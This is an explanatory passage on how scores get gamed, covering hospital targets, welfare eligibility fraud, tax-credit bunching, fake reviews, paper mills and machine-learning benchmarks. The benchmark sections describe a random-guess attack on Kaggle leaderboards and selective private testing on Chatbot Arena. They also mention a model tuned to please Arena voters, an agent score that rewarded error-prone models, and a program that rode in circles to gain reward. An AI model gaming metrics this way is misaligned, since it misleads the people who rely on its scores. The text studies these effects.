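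The rule is now stable, because refitting it to the data it produces gives the same rule again. But it is not the best rule. The college still admits four unqualified students, and a pass mark of 79 would keep all of them out. Based on last year's data, the college would expect a mark of 76 to exclude six good students and only four unqualified ones, so it has no reason to raise the mark. In fact, the six good students would each raise their scores by one mark, three of the unqualified ones would do the same, and the weakest would drop out.

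Refitting does not always settle. If a college sets each year's pass mark at last year's average score, and that average is 40 plus half the current pass mark, then a pass mark of 60 rises to 70, 75 and 77.5, and approaches 80. If candidates instead raised their average by more than one point for each point added to the pass mark, the pass mark would keep rising for as long as they could keep up. If a higher pass mark discouraged them so much that the average was 160 minus the pass mark, the pass mark would alternate between 60 and 100 for ever.

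In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved a general result about when repeatedly refitting a scoring rule converges. Roughly, it converges when a small change in the rule changes people's behaviour only a little, and when the scorer's measure of error is smooth and has a clear minimum. Spam filtering can easily violate the first condition. When a filter learns to block one phrase, spammers switch to another, and the first phrase disappears from the new training data. A filter trained only on those data then lets the first phrase through again.

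### When a score produces useful effort

The exam candidates described so far could raise their marks only through useless effort. In 2019, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan took the view that people can often raise a score by improving, and asked when a scorer who sees only the results can get them to do so. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among activities, which may be worthwhile or not. The scorer can induce a particular use of effort if no other use would produce results at least as good for less effort. When this condition holds, a weighted sum of the measured results is enough to induce it.

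For example, an hour of study might add 3 marks in the exam and 2 in coursework. An hour of cramming might add 5 in the exam only, and an hour of copying 4 in coursework only. Students then gain the most marks per hour by cramming if the course is graded entirely by exam, or by copying if it is graded entirely by coursework. But if each exam mark counts for 4 points and each coursework mark for 5, an hour of study earns 22 points, while an hour of cramming or copying earns 20.

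If the tricks were slightly more productive, with cramming earning 6 exam marks an hour and copying earning 5 coursework marks, half an hour of each would yield 3 exam marks and 2.5 coursework marks. An hour of study yields the same exam marks but fewer coursework marks, so no weighting could make study the best use of time. The college would have to make copying harder or find a new measure that rewards study.

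This doesn't contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom, because in their example no measure captured the untested lessons. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's college example, proper study improves a measure, and the tricks are inefficient enough that the right weights can discourage them. Whether real scoring systems meet these conditions is an empirical question, and one of the best-studied cases is a waiting-time target in English hospitals.

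### The four-hour target in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government told hospitals in England to send home, admit or transfer nearly every accident and emergency (A&E) patient within four hours of arrival. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the wider regime as "targets and terror". The government published star ratings for every hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals), and managers with poor figures risked losing their jobs.

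The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the service. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Hospitals also used some dubious methods. Doctors reported that managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have made those ambulances slower to reach other people. A related rule required patients to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

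A patient survey that was not used to score hospitals suggests that the official figures overstated performance. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so gaming may not explain the whole gap. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, partly because no one had systematically audited the figures.

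Effort also moved away from unmeasured work, much as the multitask model predicts. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* cites a study in which A&E doctors lost practice in skills such as complex suturing because they passed those cases to other departments to save time. The worst example in Bevan and Hood's paper involves a different target, for waiting times for first appointments at eye clinics. One large hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target didn't cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

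In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) studied all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted for the four-hour target, though isolated incidents could still have gone undetected in data on that scale. In another paper, *Effort as Investment*, Friedman and Kelman studied temporary incentives for British hospitals and found that performance improved outside the incentive period too. They attribute this to learning, which would be unlikely if hospitals had improved only by borrowing staff and cancelling operations.

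The strongest evidence of a real benefit concerns deaths. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found a large spike in the number of patients leaving A&E just before the four-hour limit. Because the target applied everywhere in England, they had no comparison group, so they used patients with much shorter or longer stays to estimate the pattern without a target. They estimated that the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those whose stays it brought under four hours.

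Some of the spike was gaming. The target raised the probability of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, but did not significantly increase the time patients spent on wards or the procedures carried out there. Gruber and colleagues infer that many of these admissions were placeholders to stop the clock. The government paid hospitals for each one, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent.

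Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points among affected patients, or 14 per cent. Gruber and colleagues compared different groups of patients to find out whether faster care or the extra admissions explained the fall. People with more serious conditions had larger reductions in waiting time but no larger increase in admissions, and their mortality fell more. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but waiting times and mortality fell by about as much as usual. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the placeholder admissions, saved lives. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where Hoe and Stoye worked, estimated that there were about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone as a result.

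These estimates assume that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours, for instance by taking doctors away from them, and that the patients whom hospitals hurried through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested both assumptions and found only small problems. The hurried patients had somewhat worse medical histories, which, if it made any difference, would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. The method measures the target's effect on hospitals that had already reorganised around it, not the effect of introducing it.

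Earlier studies provided weaker clinical evidence. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review that found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes. But comparisons from before and after the target also reflect everything else that changed in those years, and a small study can easily miss a fall of 0.4 percentage points in mortality. The fairest interpretation is that the target saved lives even though hospitals gamed it. Often the easiest way to get a patient out of A&E within four hours was to treat them sooner, which is close to the condition Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

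In 2010 the government lowered the required share of patients seen within four hours from 98 to 95 per cent. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, hospitals as a whole had not met even the lower target since July 2015. A target can reward faster treatment without supplying the beds and staff it needs. More recently, the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* criticised the pace of recovery, while NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of patients seen within four hours. That number can rise in the busiest summer ever even if the share of patients seen within four hours does not.

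## How exploits are discovered

The government told hospital managers in England about the four-hour limit, so they didn't have to discover it. Others may know only that a score exists and matters, and must work out what raises it. They can find an exploit by learning the rule, by changing things and watching the score, or by making many attempts and keeping the one that scores highest.

### Learning the rule

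In the early 1990s Colombia's government began directing more social spending at the poor and set up a census called SISBEN to identify them. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, work and income. A formula turned the answers into a score for each family, from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the results.

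*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, politicians seem to have used the interviews themselves to win votes. Many residents thought an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly in 1997. But the scores looked normal, with no break in their distribution at 47.

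Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In the 1998 records, the number of people drops abruptly just above the cut-off. Camacho and Conover measured this drop at below 0.1 in every year up to 1997, 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 at its peak in 2001.

The score was a weighted sum of answers to about 24 questions, so anyone who knew the weights could see which answers to change. Suppose a family scored 52. An official who knew the formula could choose a change worth six points and get the family under the cut-off, while one who didn't might lower the family's recorded income and still miss it. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. This means that the people altering the records had mostly changed the answers, and the software then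 calculated a lower score. A few municipalities recorded scores that the formula could not have produced.

The researchers also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose results matched on all four parts of the formula. In the places and months where such matches were most common, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of respondents in a 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person handled all the interviews. Neighbours copying each other's answers could hardly have produced this, and it looks as though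 someone found a set of answers that worked and kept entering it.

Politics seems to have been one motive. Mayors could not stand for consecutive terms, but they could help their party or a preferred successor. Where the previous mayoral election had been closer, the drop at 47 was larger in the six months before the next one. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the drop was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no significant link in interviews from the preceding six months or from a year earlier. The main estimate comes from only 132 observations, so its size is uncertain. The drop was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, though such places may differ in other ways.

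Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations, and none accounted for the pattern. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47, so the formula itself didn't produce the extra scores just below it. A recession in 1999 might have made more people poor, but when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, the scores ran smoothly through the cut-off. The mix of places surveyed changed too little for the pattern to come from municipalities getting better at finding poor neighbourhoods, or from poorer municipalities doing their interviews later. Families could have lowered their scores by hiding belongings, but this wouldn't explain why a sharp break appeared at exactly 47 in 1998. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7 per cent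 of the health and social security budget.

The pamphlet was one change, but residents were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which made a low score a more valuable favour. Municipalities already had the scoring software, so a determined official could have entered invented families and noted the results, but publishing the formula made this unnecessary. For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new formula and kept it secret.

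### Trial with feedback

People can also find an exploit without seeing the formula if they can learn their score and try again. The country of Georgia pays poor households a cash benefit that falls in steps as their welfare score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. A household that disagrees with its score can ask for a new assessment after a year. In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that the distribution of first scores was smooth around 65,000, but that scores after reassessment bunched just below it. The share of households that asked for a reassessment jumped from about 10 to 30 per cent at that threshold. Reassessments started by the welfare agency showed no such jump.

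At the second visit, these households were less likely to report livestock, probably because they had sold or hidden the animals. McConnell and Millán-Quijano found no similar change in land or buildings, which are harder to hide. A household could do this knowing only that it had narrowly missed a better payment and that inspectors count livestock.

Machine learning competitions allow many more attempts. The host publishes examples, such as photographs, but withholds the correct labels. Contestants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. On Kaggle, the best-known competition platform, the public score uses only some of the hidden labels, and the host keeps the rest for the final ranking.

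The crudest way to probe such a leaderboard is to change one predicted label and resubmit. If the score rises, the new label is right, and if it falls, the old one was. This takes one submission per label, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses random guesses and needs far fewer submissions.

Suppose a contest to classify photographs bases its public score on 4,000 yes-or-no labels. A list of random guesses will get about 50 per cent right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. A contestant submits 700 such lists and keeps the half or so that score above 50 per cent, which by luck average about 50.6 per cent. The contestant then submits a combined list, using the most common answer among the kept lists for each label. Because the lists' slight advantages add up, the combined list should get about 59 per cent of the public labels right. It will still get about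 50 per cent of the labels reserved for the final ranking, because the contestant has learned nothing about the photographs.

Blum and Hardt proved that the false improvement grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of public labels. Rounding the scores helps prevent this only if the rounding is coarse. With 4,000 labels, the attack still works when published scores are accurate to within 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much too fine to stop it.

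An honest contestant can do much the same by accident. Someone who tries fifty small adjustments to a model and keeps each one that raises the public score will keep some that help only on the public labels. Publishers learn from feedback in a similar way when they edit a page and watch its search ranking.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on examples that have never been used for feedback. This prevents leaderboard gaming from deciding the prize but leaves the public leaderboard unreliable while the competition runs.

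### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. It also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the margin is one percentage point and a contestant's best score is 62 per cent, a submission that scores 62.4 will appear as 62, and one that scores 63.3 will appear as 63.

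The random-guess attack requires the contestant to know which lists scored slightly above average, and the Ladder hides this. It also limits how much a contestant can learn in total. With a margin of one point, a contestant can make at most about a hundred improvements between 0 and 100 per cent, however many lists they submit. Every other reply shows only that the submission wasn't clearly better.

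This gives a much better guarantee. On an ordinary leaderboard, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the possible error ten times as large. Blum and Hardt's bound for the Ladder is proportional to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), which grows by only about a quarter. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly √(log *k* / *n*). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between these two bounds with a randomised version of the Ladder. With ten times as many labels, the randomised version's bound shrinks by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.2 for the original.

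Choosing the margin is difficult because a large one hides real progress. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a version that sets the margin automatically by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would readily produce. Under their attack, its scores stayed within the error they expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. Contestants had overfitted little in that competition, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to honest contestants, but it doesn't show that the Ladder stops real gaming.

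The guarantee also assumes one account per contestant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the host would need about ten times as many labels if a contestant used ten accounts.

### The best of many attempts

A scored party can gain from luck without learning anything about the rule. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good entries, whose scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one entry scores below *x* is Φ(*x*), the normal cumulative probability, so the chance that all ten do is Φ(*x*)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*x*) is 0.933, which happens at *x* = 1.50. The best of the ten is therefore as likely as not to be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its average is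 slightly higher:

∫ *x* × 10 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of *x*.

| Equally good entries | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The first few extra entries help most. Going from one entry to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, and going from ten to a hundred adds less than one.

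Real entries usually differ in quality too. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of ten will be about 22 points above the mean. On average, half of that lead is real, as with the employer's test, so a developer who publishes the best score has found a better entry but overstated its quality.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

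Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. In March 2024, the site's operators, LMSYS (2024), published rules that let developers test an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The operators gave the developer the result privately and removed the model from the site.

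In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for privately tested models on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. They counted 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A developer could release the variant with the best score and leave the others unpublished. Singh and colleagues didn't have the private scores, so they could not measure how much any company gained.

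In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the paper still gives an older figure of about 100 points for 10 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operators, by then called LMArena, put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and objected that the original graph depended on an arbitrary choice of variance.

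According to the table of expected best scores, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants, while a gain of 11 points from 50 implies about 5. The two sides were measuring different things. Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in quality, while the operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical models, where every difference is luck. The note argues that finding a developer's best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in.

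Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, entering the same model twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

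Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't help if a variant is better only at pleasing Arena's voters, because the new voters will probably have the same tastes. Meta's Llama 4 entry shows that this concern is realistic. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement from Arena's operators that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

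Singh and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

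Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena pointed to its 2024 rules and said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. But it also promised to state this explicitly in future, and the absence of academic laboratories suggests that not everyone had understood the policy. Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main problem, that companies could withdraw dozens of models without anyone seeing their scores.

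LMArena first planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model had enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing every score and strictly limiting private variants, perhaps to three at a time. The site is now called Arena, and its policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants and keep results private. Developers who offer a model on the site before its official release must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they will release.

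The operators have also found gaps. In 2026 they introduced a ranking of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. One of its scores measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while one that got everything right the first time earned none. A developer training models to do well on this score could have rewarded error-prone behaviour without noticing. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

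### Cost, speed and intention

Learning a published rule takes almost no effort, and one person who reads it can tell a whole town, as may have happened with the 45,000 people who had a score of 31. The difficulty of trial and error depends on what each attempt demands and how much the result reveals. A Georgian household had to wait a year and might have to part with its livestock, while a Kaggle contestant only had to upload another list of guesses. Picking the best of many attempts can be expensive if each one is an AI model, but a developer usually has several versions anyway, and on Arena the public supplied the votes for free.

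In Colombia, the break at 47 appeared within about a year of the pamphlet. Trial and error is slower when each attempt depends on the result of the last, although a computer can make thousands of attempts quickly. Independent attempts can run at the same time, which is how Meta could test 27 variants in one month.

Intention matters most when the exploit comes from a published rule, because someone has to read the rule and act on it. The 45,000 matching records in Colombia, for example, are hard to explain as an accident. But a Kaggle contestant can overfit the public labels while trying to build a better model, and nobody intended the cycling program to ride in circles. Choosing the best of many versions also requires no bad intent, since a developer who tests ten and releases the winner may sincerely believe its score.

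## How exploits spread among people and firms

People can use an exploit without discovering it themselves. They may hear about it from a neighbour, pay a firm that knows it, or train in a workplace where everyone already uses it. How far it spreads depends mainly on how fast people learn it from each other and how fast the scorer catches them.

### A model of copying

Let *x* be the share of scored parties who use an exploit. Users meet non-users at a rate proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), and some of these meetings turn a non-user into a user. Meanwhile, the scorer detects and stops a fixed proportion of users. If *b* is the monthly rate of copying and *d* is the monthly rate of detection, then

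rate of change of *x* = *b* × *x*(1 − *x*) − *d* × *x*.

When hardly anyone uses the exploit, 1 − *x* is close to 1, so the share grows at a rate of about *b* − *d*. The exploit therefore spreads only if *b* exceeds *d*. As it spreads, fewer people remain to copy it, and growth stops when *b*(1 − *x*) = *d*, or *x* = 1 − *d*/*b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and 1 per cent of people use the exploit at the start. The share of users reaches about 10 per cent at month 6 and 48 per cent at month 12, then levels off at 80 per cent. If the scorer tripled the detection rate to 0.3, the share would be only 9 per cent at month 12 and would level off at 40 per cent. A detection rate of 0.5 or more would eventually eliminate the exploit, although at 0.5 users would go undetected for two months on average.

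These numbers are only illustrative. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas in practice knowledge tends to stay within families, trades and towns. In the model, people who get caught can start again the next month, and their example deters nobody. The reward also never shrinks, though a trick for reaching the top of a ranking is worth less once every rival uses it. The model leaves out people who find the exploit on their own.

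To see how much independent discovery matters, suppose that nobody copies the exploit but non-users discover it at a rate of 2 per cent a month, with *d* still at 0.1.

| Month | Share of users if people only copy | Share of users if people only discover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 10% | 9% |
| 12 | 48% | 13% |
| 18 | 76% | 15% |
| 24 | 80% | 16% |

A researcher who measured the share of people using the exploit only at month 6 could not tell whether it spread by copying or by independent discovery. The two patterns diverge later, because copying speeds up as more people use the exploit, while discovery is fastest at the start. A scorer can eliminate an exploit that people only copy, but one that they can easily find for themselves will keep coming back.

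Even a full curve doesn't prove copying, since use of an exploit could also accelerate because the reward is growing. Better evidence comes from tracking how the same people's behaviour changes when they get new neighbours.

### Neighbours and a tax credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the income of low-paid working families in the United States. In 2008 a family with two children received 40 cents of credit for each dollar it earned, up to about $12,000. Further earnings added nothing to the credit and eventually reduced it. Self-employed people also paid about 14 cents in payroll taxes on each extra dollar of profit. Reporting another $1,000 gained a self-employed family with two children about $260 if its income was below $12,000, but cost it about $140 if its income was just above that. Such a family therefore gained the most by reporting about $12,000, whatever it had really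 earned.

Employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but self-employed people report their own income. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods*, measured how many people in each postcode area reported self-employment income that gave them the largest possible refund from the Earned Income Tax Credit. This bunching varied a great deal between areas, and they used it to measure how well local people knew the credit's rules. Random IRS audits indicate that most of the bunching came from misreporting rather than a change in how much people worked.

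The best evidence of spread comes from people who moved. Those who moved to an area with more bunching soon became more likely to bunch, while those who moved to an area with less bunching changed little. If local conditions such as lax enforcement or plenty of informal work had caused the bunching, people should have stopped when they left. The pattern fits an explanation based on knowledge, which people can pick up in a new place and keep when they leave.

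This separates learning from independent discovery about as well as a study can without an experiment. It doesn't show whom people learned from, which could have been a relative or a paid tax preparer who entered the same convenient figure for hundreds of clients. It also doesn't explain how the first people in each area found out, though they may have read the rules.

Knowing the rules also affected honest behaviour. Chetty and colleagues looked at parents who became eligible for a larger credit when a child was born. In areas with a lot of bunching, these parents' wages changed much more than those of parents elsewhere, mostly through increases in the range where the credit rises with earnings. Wages are hard to invent, so these were probably real changes in work, which the credit was partly meant to encourage.

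Detection also changes how people behave, including people who didn't cheat. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* compares people whom the IRS audited by post with similar people whom it didn't, using partly random features of how the IRS chose cases. In later years, the audited people were less likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and less likely to file a tax return at all. Many had lost the credit because they didn't reply or didn't send enough evidence, so some of those who stopped claiming were probably entitled to it.

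### A market for five-star reviews

A taxpayer can misreport income without help, but an online seller who wants a product to look popular needs reviews from many accounts that look like real customers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between March and October 2020, about 23 groups were active on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members, though some people belonged to several, and sellers posted an average of 568 requests per group per day. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Facebook sometimes deleted them, but they quickly reappeared.

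A seller posted a photo of the product with some search terms. A reviewer used those terms to find the product on Amazon, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon. The reviewer paid full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, ideally with photos. The seller then refunded the money through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller also offered a commission, averaging about $6. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

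Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. One fake review costs the seller that $15 plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission. An ordinary sale brings a profit of $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need about eight extra sales. The exploit is therefore more profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, which are often of poor quality.

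Sherry He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews. After the sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during this period, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews.

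Amazon purged an unusually large number of reviews in mid-March 2020, which allowed a better test. The researchers identified 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time and so gained few or no extra reviews. The sales rank of these products (where 1 is best) got about 22 per cent worse, while products promoted at other times improved their rank by about 16 per cent. Together, these figures imply that buying reviews made the rank number nearly a third lower than it would otherwise have been.

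The comparison group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, though the researchers used matching to reduce these differences. The purge also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which suddenly changed what people bought online. The researchers compared products within the same weeks, which removes shocks that affected all products equally but not those that affected only some. Reassuringly, the gap disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later.

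Amazon deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews on these products, after a mean of more than 100 days and a median of 53. The median recruitment campaign lasted six days. The seller had often already made the extra sales by the time Amazon acted, so the copying model's assumption that detection ends the reward fits this case poorly.

Later ratings suggest that customers suffer when sellers buy reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* that average weekly ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruitment began, more than 20 per cent of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Customers may also leave low ratings to correct an inflated average, but that too implies that the average had misled them. Some economists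 had argued that sellers of good new products might buy reviews to get noticed, much as they might buy advertising, without harming customers.

The study explains why sellers bought reviews but not how they learned to do it. The researchers traced the sellers of some products through trademark records, and 84 per cent of those products came from sellers in China, mostly in Shenzhen or Guangzhou. Neighbouring firms may have copied each other, or these cities may be where firms make such products. Many sellers could also have found the groups on their own, since it took only one search.

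The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into fake reviews in May 2020. In June 2025 Amazon gave it undertakings to improve detection and to penalise sellers and reviewers who break the rules.

### Paper mills

Universities often hire and promote scientists partly on how many papers they have published. Paper mills sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or places in the list of authors, to people who need a higher count. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025) puts their number at more than 1,000 and notes that they advertise openly. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026), an opinion article by a journal editor, the first and last author places cost the most, and the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper.

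Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for traces of organised fraud in published work. They collected 2,213 articles that appeared to share images with other articles, although each supposedly described its own experiment. The articles formed clusters, and those within a cluster tended to come from the same publishers at around the same time. This looks like mass production, probably with help from inside the journals, because scientists reusing images independently would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

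At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had accepted unusually many papers that the journal later retracted or that attracted comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists mostly point out problems in published work. These editors made up 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors and handled 1.3 per cent of its articles, but 30 per cent of its retracted ones. More than half of them had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. Members of one group sent most of their own submissions to one another.

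Brokers connect customers with journals. An Indian business called the Academic Research and Development Association lists journals in which it guarantees publication for a fee. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One listed journal, on HIV care, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus, a database that many institutions use to decide which papers count, later dropped a third of its journals that were on the business's 2020 list, compared with 0.5 per cent of its journals overall. In 2021 the business replaced a group of dropped journals with others, so customers could keep buying the same service without knowing which journals Scopus still included.

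Richardson and colleagues also compared how fast suspected paper-mill articles and retractions grew. The last column of the table converts the doubling times into growth over six years.

| Yearly number of articles | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
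| All scientific articles | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The growth in suspect articles may not measure the growth in fraud. The researchers combined lists from specialists, who search some fields much harder than others and may have become better at spotting fakes. Fraud may always have been common, and people may have only recently started looking. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, adds that there is still no standard definition of a paper mill. The researchers also projected, rather than observed, the trends beyond 2020. The comparison with retractions is more reliable, because better detection should also lead to more retractions. Journals had retracted only 29 per cent of the suspect articles that the researchers could match to a publication database.

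The shared images and the editors' dealings with each other are good evidence that people coordinated rather than discovering the exploit independently. They don't show how customers first heard of the service, or whether a commercial mill or an informal group of colleagues was behind a given paper. In some places, the practice may be so common that newcomers hardly need to be told about it. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey from 2022–23 in which 46.7 per cent of medical residents at hospitals in south-west China said they had bought or sold papers, written papers for others or let others write theirs.

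Richardson explains the temptation to cheat with a game in which five players each have $10 and can put it into a shared pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes everything, each player gains $5. If one player contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, that player gains $12 and the others $2 each. In repeated laboratory games, most players contribute less over time as they see that holding back pays better. Similarly, an honest scientist who loses a job to someone with bought papers sees that cheating is rewarded.

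*Beyond genuine collaboration* (2026) cites rough estimates that 3 to 15 per cent of the biomedical literature is suspect, depending on the field and the strictness of the test. It also reports that only about 0.15 per cent of systematic reviews published between 2013 and 2024 directly cite retracted paper-mill articles. That figure is somewhat encouraging, but it excludes citations of fake papers that journals haven't retracted, which are probably the majority.

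AI is making fake papers cheaper. The editor's article says that paper mills once employed people with PhDs to prepare manuscripts but now also use AI to write them, and that they fabricate studies using public datasets. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing another fake paper is approaching zero while peer review remains expensive, though he thinks software could also help detect fraud. Both are opinion pieces rather than measurements. In the copying model, cheaper papers would raise *b*, and *d* would keep up only if peer review became much faster or cheaper.

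### Selection without intent

Bad methods can also spread without anyone deciding to cheat. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that poor research methods persist in fields such as psychology, despite decades of warnings from statisticians, because they produce more papers. Publishing more helps researchers get jobs, where they train the next generation in the same methods.

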